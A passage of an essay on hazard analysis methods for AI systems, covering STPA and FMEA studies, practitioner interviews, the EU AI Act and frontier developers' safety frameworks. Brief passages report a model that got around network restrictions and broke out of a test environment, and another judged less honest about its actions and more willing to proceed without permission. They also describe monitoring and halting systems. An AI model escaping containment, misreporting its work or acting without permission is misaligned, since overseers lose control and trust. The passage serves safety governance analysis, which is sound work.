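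Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers found. Here the total was whatever the students had listed, so a requirement that every group missed did not lower anyone's score. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%, which would happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest lists, but not how much the lists overlapped. Although 21 students took part, there were only three lists for each method.

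Their experiment is still the fairest of these comparisons, because every group used every method. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, in this case over Functional Hazard Analysis, in which analysts start from a system's intended functions and consider how each could fail.

Companies have to decide whether the extra findings justify the engineers' time, and results from students working on a train door don't show whether they do. The teams that keep Google's online services running have used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems. Google describes a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota that was too small. Engineers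 had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the program notified nobody that a cut was pending. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

Google's engineers had concentrated on the formula for adjusting quotas and knew less about the usage figures that went into it. An analyst using STPA would examine those figures, because the method requires considering what happens when a controller's feedback is wrong. Google appears to be applying STPA to this program with hindsight, but it says it has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems. Each analysis took "engineer-weeks", and together they produced hundreds of scenarios.

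Google also says its engineers fixed the problems they found, some with quick repairs and some with planned redesigns. It does not say how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage, or what the same engineers would have found in an ordinary design review. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says his team at Google caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. The source is a conference programme in which Klein, an engineer, summarises his own team's success. In the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google's engineers discuss adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, so Google's results may not apply to the version in the handbook.

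### How much depends on the analyst

Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably reach different results. They consider this a minor problem in their study because both analysts were experienced. But two experienced analysts may still look for different faults if, for example, one has spent 20 years on railway signalling and the other is a university researcher.

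None of these studies had several people independently apply the same method to the same system, so the nine hazards found only with STPA could be due to the method or to the person using it. If two people using FMEA had also disagreed on eight or nine hazards, differences between people could account for the whole gap between the methods.

Analysts may differ even more in the hazards they find when those hazards involve unfair treatment or misplaced trust, because these are harder to think of. Rainer and Menon (2025) point out in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* that fairness and transparency already appear in guidance documents and standards, but analysts find it harder to identify hazards such as systemic racial discrimination, the flattening of cultural differences, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily). They argue that finding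 these hazards takes creativity and collaboration, and propose a group of techniques based on HAZOP.

In a HAZOP, a leader guides a team of five or six people with different expertise through a design. The team uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to prompt questions about how the system could depart from the design. For the sepsis alert, "more" might lead a nurse to ask what happens if doctors rely on the alert more than its designers intended. The guide word makes the question more likely to come up, but answering it still takes someone who has worked on a ward.

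If Rainer and Menon are right about creativity, structured methods can reduce the differences between analysts but not remove them. A company would then gain more from including the nurse in the analysis than from choosing the best method, and it would have to accept that a different team might have listed different hazards.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can quickly produce long lists and fill in tables. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 hazards with the model's help. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. By comparison, PHASE's instructions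 limit analysts to ten losses.

The only measure of quality was the researchers' judgement that many of the hazards would not have occurred to them, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Another entry was the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard under the handbook's rules. The model also generated 10 to 15 remedies for each hazard, at least 500 in total.

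When a list of hazards takes almost no effort to produce, most of the work is in deciding which ones matter. Hong and colleagues developed remedies for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users being unable to withdraw their consent. They chose these to illustrate the procedure, so they were not necessarily neglecting hikers' safety. But a hurried team working on a real product could make the same choice and leave the app recommending a mountain path in a storm.

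The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* makes it harder for a model to skip part of the analysis. For every control action, the software creates an entry for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each entry by describing a danger or explaining why none applies, though what it writes can still be wrong. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

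The researchers also measured how far different models agreed, and the result depended heavily on how they matched entries. Their original software compared labels and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. They replaced it with a program that counts shared words. A third program, which compares meanings, increased the share of matched entries by 43 to 61 percentage points. The shared-words program would miss, for example, that "the responsible AI team sends requirements too late" and "filter rules reach developers after the deadline" describe the same problem.

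The study mainly compared results with its own list of 29 principles for hazard analysis tools. When given the tool's design, a pair of leading models recovered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. This shows that stronger models reproduce more of what the researchers had already written down, but not how many real hazards they would find in a device such as an insulin pump. Measuring that would require a list of hazards that experts had prepared beforehand or a record of later accidents.

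### Why the comparisons leave out audits

All these comparisons are between hazard analysis methods or between analysts. Engineers in industries such as aviation and car manufacturing already have to analyse hazards, so they want to know which method to use. FMEA and STPA are also easy to compare, because both can start from the same design documents and produce a list of things that could go wrong.

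An output audit needs a working model and produces measurements, such as the share of septic infants that an alert misses. There is no obvious way to compare that number with a hazard analysis entry such as "the doctor relies on the alert's silence". A researcher would first have to turn both into the same kind of finding, for example by asking an independent panel what specific danger each result would have revealed to the hospital. The comparison is also harder because a hazard analysis is most useful before the model exists, when an output audit is not yet possible.

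The Google researchers came closest to a comparison when they checked their findings against published research, which includes audits of image datasets. Some of the problems were already known, such as filters that fail to catch all sexual content. Others, such as the late requirements, had not been published, as far as the researchers knew. Rismani and colleagues point out that companies usually keep their internal processes confidential, so Google's own auditors may still have known about these problems.

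Even if STPA clearly outperformed FMEA, a company would therefore be unsure whether to add STPA to its audits. FMEA could be the weaker method and still find most of what the audits miss.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The test with old sepsis records would show whether a hazard analysis team and an audit team could each find one planted fault. To compare everything else the teams found, an independent panel would have to discard the wrong findings and match those that described the same hazard. The panel could then count the hazards found only by the hazard analysis team, only by the audit team, and by both. Researchers can use these counts to estimate how many hazards neither team found, with a method that biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations.

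Let A be the set of hazards that one team finds and B the set that the other finds. |A| and |B| are the numbers of hazards in each, and |A∩B| is the number in both. The estimated total is

N = |A| × |B| / |A∩B|

Suppose the hazard analysts find 30 hazards, the auditors find 24, and 12 are the same. The auditors have found 12 of the analysts' 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of the hazards the analysts missed, their 24 are 40% of the total, so N is 60. The teams have found 42 different hazards between them (30 + 24 − 12), which leaves an estimated 18 unfound.

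For the collision-avoidance system, the formula gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The analysts found 30, which would leave about six unfound. But the count of 13 shared hazards depends on how the researchers matched them. Two broad hazards in the STPA each correspond to two narrower ones in the FMEA, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 in the STPA. Merging the narrower hazards reduces the FMEA to 19 entries and raises the estimated total to 38, which would leave eight unfound.

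The formula assumes that the teams work independently, so that each is no more likely to find a hazard the other found than one the other missed. This is doubtful in hazard analysis because some hazards are obvious to everyone. A system might have 20 obvious hazards, each of which either team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team would find 26 hazards, and they would share 17. The formula would estimate a total of about 40, implying that five hazards remained to be found, when the actual number would be 65.

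Shared information causes the same error. If both teams interview the same developer, they will hear about the same problems and miss whatever he forgot to mention. The formula also cannot account for a type of hazard that neither team considers. The estimate of six to eight unfound hazards in the collision-avoidance system does not include drivers' mistakes, because neither analyst listed any.

The formula could also overestimate the total when one team analyses hazards and the other audits outputs. Auditors are good at finding gaps in accuracy between groups, while hazard analysts are good at finding missing feedback between teams. If each team mostly finds what the other misses, they will share few hazards. With six shared hazards instead of 12, the estimate in the first example would double to 120. False findings also inflate the estimate. If ten of the analysts' 30 hazards were false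 and the auditors had found none of those ten, removing them would lower the estimated total from 60 to 40 and the estimated number unfound from 18 to eight.

The estimate is therefore only a rough guide, and a company would learn more from the count of confirmed hazards that only one team found. To interpret that count, researchers would need at least two teams for each approach. Suppose two hazard analysis teams, working separately, have 12 of their 30 hazards in common. If a hazard analysis team and an audit team of similar skill also have 12 in common, the company might gain just as much by hiring a second team of auditors.

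## What it takes to introduce a joint analysis: practitioners' reactions, company frameworks and law

A company that pays for a hazard analysis still needs people from several teams to take part. Engineers have to explain what they built, and a manager has to act on the results when the launch date is close. Two groups of researchers asked practitioners about this before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their findings are partly out of date, but they are still the most direct evidence of how AI staff react to these methods.

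### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked their 30 practitioners how they assessed social and ethical risks, then showed them FMEA and STPA. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The lead author spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and about ten minutes discussing it. She alternated which method she presented first.

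Participants at four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews. Reviewers usually began by listing possible harms, drawing on published research and brainstorming, while engineers ran tests such as comparing accuracy between groups. Once a product was on sale, participants had no rigorous way of finding harms and relied on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people working on machine learning to write down a model of the entire system, which the second step of STPA requires.

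The participants strongly agreed that either method would give their work a useful structure. FMEA resembled exercises they already did, but they noticed it didn't prompt them to think about how people would use the product. They liked that STPA starts from what stakeholders could lose. Some thought its unsafe control actions corresponded to design choices, which developers could examine early.

The practitioners also had doubts. An ethicist warned that analysts who model social life as control and feedback have to rely on inadequate proxies. Others asked how they could apply either method to a language model with no defined use. Some wanted to know how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. A product manager said the methods were so different from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person and change their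 incentives. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of its results, and the case analyses published since then would give them little.

The participants' doubts are more informative than their praise, because they knew their own companies well but had only a five-minute introduction to the methods. A researcher interested in the methods gave that introduction, so the participants may have been polite, and there was too little time for proper feedback on loss scenarios. Some of what they described about their companies has since improved, according to the review by Deng and colleagues, but the conflict with launch dates persists.

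### Why teams skip hazard analysis

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and held eight half-hour interviews. Participants included a safety lead at an autonomous vehicle company, consultants and a university instructor. The researchers suspect that the subject discouraged some people from taking part, because knowing about a risk can make a company liable for it. Two participants asked to see the questions beforehand.

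The same fear discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards at all. Formal hazard analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, and teams elsewhere often skipped it because they thought it took too long. One participant had tried a new method at a company where staff appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for their schedule. Another said that as soon as you finish reviewing the work, you have to start again.

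One team also typically excluded its designer from discussions of hazards because his job title did not include "AI". A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from a safety team they considered not technical enough. Either problem could spoil an STPA, because the designer may be the only person who has watched customers use the product, and the withheld details may belong in the diagram.

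Martelaro and colleagues conclude that companies make little use of formal methods mainly because the methods do not meet practitioners' needs. Their interviews support an explanation based on organization and incentives at least as well. Participants wanted something better than their spreadsheets, but better software would not have brought the designer into the meeting or made anyone less afraid of liability. One participant's former employer had changed the incentive by paying a bonus to anyone who reported a potential failure that later occurred, although an employee whose warning prevented the failure would get nothing.

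### How several teams could share an analysis

The PHASE guideline mostly leaves companies to decide which staff should do what. For the sepsis alert, the developers and the hospital could begin by having a nurse, a parent, and specialists in safety, fairness and privacy each write a list of losses without seeing the others' lists. Writing the lists separately makes it harder for the most senior person to decide what counts as a loss. A facilitator would then merge the duplicates and record who suggested each loss.

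An analyst would next interview each team and draft the control structure, which everyone would correct at a joint meeting. Disagreements about the diagram are also findings. For example, the developers might believe that the hospital tells them when doctors ignore alarms, although nobody at the hospital has ever reported this to them.

Each requirement would then need one owner with the power to carry it out. Suppose doctors are required to make their usual checks whether or not the alert has sounded. The head of the ward could own this requirement and measure the time from an infant's first symptoms to the blood test, before and after the alert was introduced. The fairness specialist could compare the same times between groups of infants, so both teams could use one set of measurements.

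The teams would also agree in advance on what would make them reopen the analysis, such as a retrained model, a new alarm threshold, a new type of patient or a serious incident. The analyst would revisit only the parts of the diagram that the change affects, which would partly address the complaint about always starting again. Someone would still have to judge what a change affects, and a seemingly small update could affect more than they expect.

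Companies and researchers have tried several of these parts separately. In the PHASE cases, the lead author listed loss of life and loss of privacy together. Google's engineers have applied STPA to online services. OpenAI revisited its safeguards after incidents during internal use of a model in 2026. It paused that use, added monitoring, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports under EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. None of these efforts had a company's safety and fairness teams working on the same analysis.

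### Who could delay a launch

Interviewees told Rismani and colleagues in 2022 that some ethics reviews were optional, so a team in a hurry could skip them, and that assessors might have no power to act on what they found. Frontier developers have more formal arrangements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Members of the advisory group can therefore only argue for a delay.

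In September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for training its most capable models. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the guidelines call for dissenting views and for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. Ideally, he would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop the work is not concentrated at one level of management.

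More approvers catch more mistakes but also block more harmless launches. Suppose any of three approvers can block a launch, and each independently misses 40% of dangerous launches and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. Together they would miss 6.4% of the dangerous launches (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) but block about 14% of the safe ones. Extra approvers are most useful when they have their own sources of information. If all three relied on the same hazard analysis and it left out the overtrusting doctor, they would probably all miss that hazard.

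One compromise would be to let the head of safety, fairness or privacy delay a launch for up to two weeks. Only the chief executive could end the delay early, and would have to give the board written reasons, so that there is a record of the decision. The rule would cause some unnecessary delays, and neither interview study tested it.

Whoever has this authority also needs a practical way to use it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions on 20 September 2026. It has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company can interrupt its work when an AI breaks out of a test environment, but it might not respond the same way if a fairness specialist found a serious disparity.

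### Merging the process or keeping teams apart

The main objection to a joint analysis is that one team's priorities could crowd out another's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That definition makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but if a company used it to rank all its risks, the health score that passed over sick Black patients would rank very low, because the harm was spread across many hospitals and years.

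A single list of losses makes the competition between teams worse. PHASE limits analysts to ten losses, so if three teams each proposed five different ones, they would have to cut fifteen losses to ten by combining or dropping some. The team with the most influence would probably keep its own losses on the list.

Merging the teams could also remove independent review. According to Rismani and colleagues, the ethicists and social scientists who often identified the risks worked outside the product teams and were not subject to launch incentives, but they had to persuade the engineers who could change the product. Merging would spare them that effort but take away their independence, and a reviewer who helped to write a hazard analysis would find it hard to notice what it leaves out.

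The alternative is to keep the teams separate but have them share a hazard record. Each team would use its own methods and report to its own manager, but would enter every finding in the same form, listing the dangerous state, the people it could harm, the decision behind it and the person responsible for fixing it. Named people in the other teams would have to say within a set time whether the finding affected their work. Only the team that entered a hazard could close it, so a product manager could overrule the fairness team about a launch but could not close its finding.

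Such a record might have helped OpenAI's leaders in July 2026 by letting them look up what staff had learnt from the June alert. They would still have had to recognise that the entry was important, perhaps among hundreds of others. Fear of liability might also discourage people from writing down what they know.

The greater weakness is that a shared record contains only what the teams have already found, so it could easily miss hazards that arise between them. For a large company, the best arrangement is therefore probably to keep the teams separate, give them a shared record, and have someone who belongs to none of them lead a joint analysis of the handovers between them. This judgement is based on the weaknesses of each option, since neither interview study compared them. A start-up with a dozen employees has no separate teams to keep and would need an outside reviewer for independence.

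### A method that needs the cooperation it promises

A program manager told Rismani and colleagues that STPA would require more organisation across teams and experts. The researchers accept that poor incentives, too few perspectives and a lack of resources could undermine any such method. The argument for joint analysis is therefore partly circular, because companies whose teams do not share information would gain the most from it but are the least able to carry it out.

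A joint analysis can start before everyone agrees to it, because the analyst needs access to people more than their agreement, as the PHASE cases showed. A company could start with one product and one willing manager. If an engineer refused to explain how an update reaches customers, the analyst could mark the missing information on the diagram, as Carlucci and colleagues did with gaps in public documents.

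A hazard analysis can show a manager that two teams need to talk, but it does not oblige the manager to make them do so. Rismani and colleagues point out that makers of cars and medical devices adopted safety engineering alongside changes in regulation and in their organisations. Martelaro and colleagues found that companies used formal methods mainly where they had to comply with standards. Both observations suggest that pressure to act may have to come from outside the company.

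### What laws and standards require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a joint analysis. It obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in one continuous process throughout a system's life. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, what they learn after the product is on the market, and the knowledge and training they can expect users to have, so a good accuracy figure could not be the whole assessment.

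The Act requires one process, but it does not require a single team to run it or prescribe a method such as STPA. A provider could have its safety, privacy and fairness departments each write a chapter without reading the others'. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information, so a hazard caused by how a hospital staffs its wards might fall outside it.

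Providers do not have to comply yet. The original deadline for many high-risk systems was August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. It will be some time before anyone can study whether Article 9 changes how teams work.

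The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, and their developers can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes what the company does under the code. Under the code, developers must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists, and they should also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. A developer can therefore follow the code and still leave most fairness work to another team.

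Rules can still change what a developer examines. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion risks outside that framework. A year later, harmful manipulation was one of the four risk categories in the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

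ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assess risks and the effects of their AI systems on individuals and society, and to assign responsibilities. They choose their own methods, so a certificate is weak evidence that anyone looked carefully for hazards between teams. An inspector could confirm that every document existed, as inspectors did at Shell's plant in Moerdijk. OpenAI says only that the standard informs its approach.

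### Frontier developers' frameworks since 2025

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, June 2025) found that frontier developers' safety frameworks described no detailed, structured method for identifying and analysing hazards. Developers have since become more interested in safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British government's AI Security Institute explains that a company-wide framework sets general rules, and a safety case can help a developer check a particular system against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers are exploring documentation inspired by safety cases.

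OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are a step in this direction. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI recommends that developers review training data, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and set up alerts that can pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use of a finished model or its release to customers.

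OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further. The company says it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The advisory group may review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. Its expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

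OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's summary of press reports, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. These tests were output audits, so a company willing to delay a release can do so based on an audit alone.

A safety case does not replace a hazard analysis, because it can address only hazards that someone has already found, and it could be convincing about those while missing others. thezvi has a similar worry about relying on lists of remaining risks. Neither his outline of the September guidelines nor the report by The Indian Express describes a structured search for hazards or mentions unfair treatment.

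OpenAI's governance framework includes one practice close to process-oriented analysis. When OpenAI decides that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Nobody at Moerdijk had asked when the reasons for accepting the catalyst might no longer hold. If a company assigned a named person to watch each condition, with the authority to reopen the decision, it would have a trigger for repeating the analysis.
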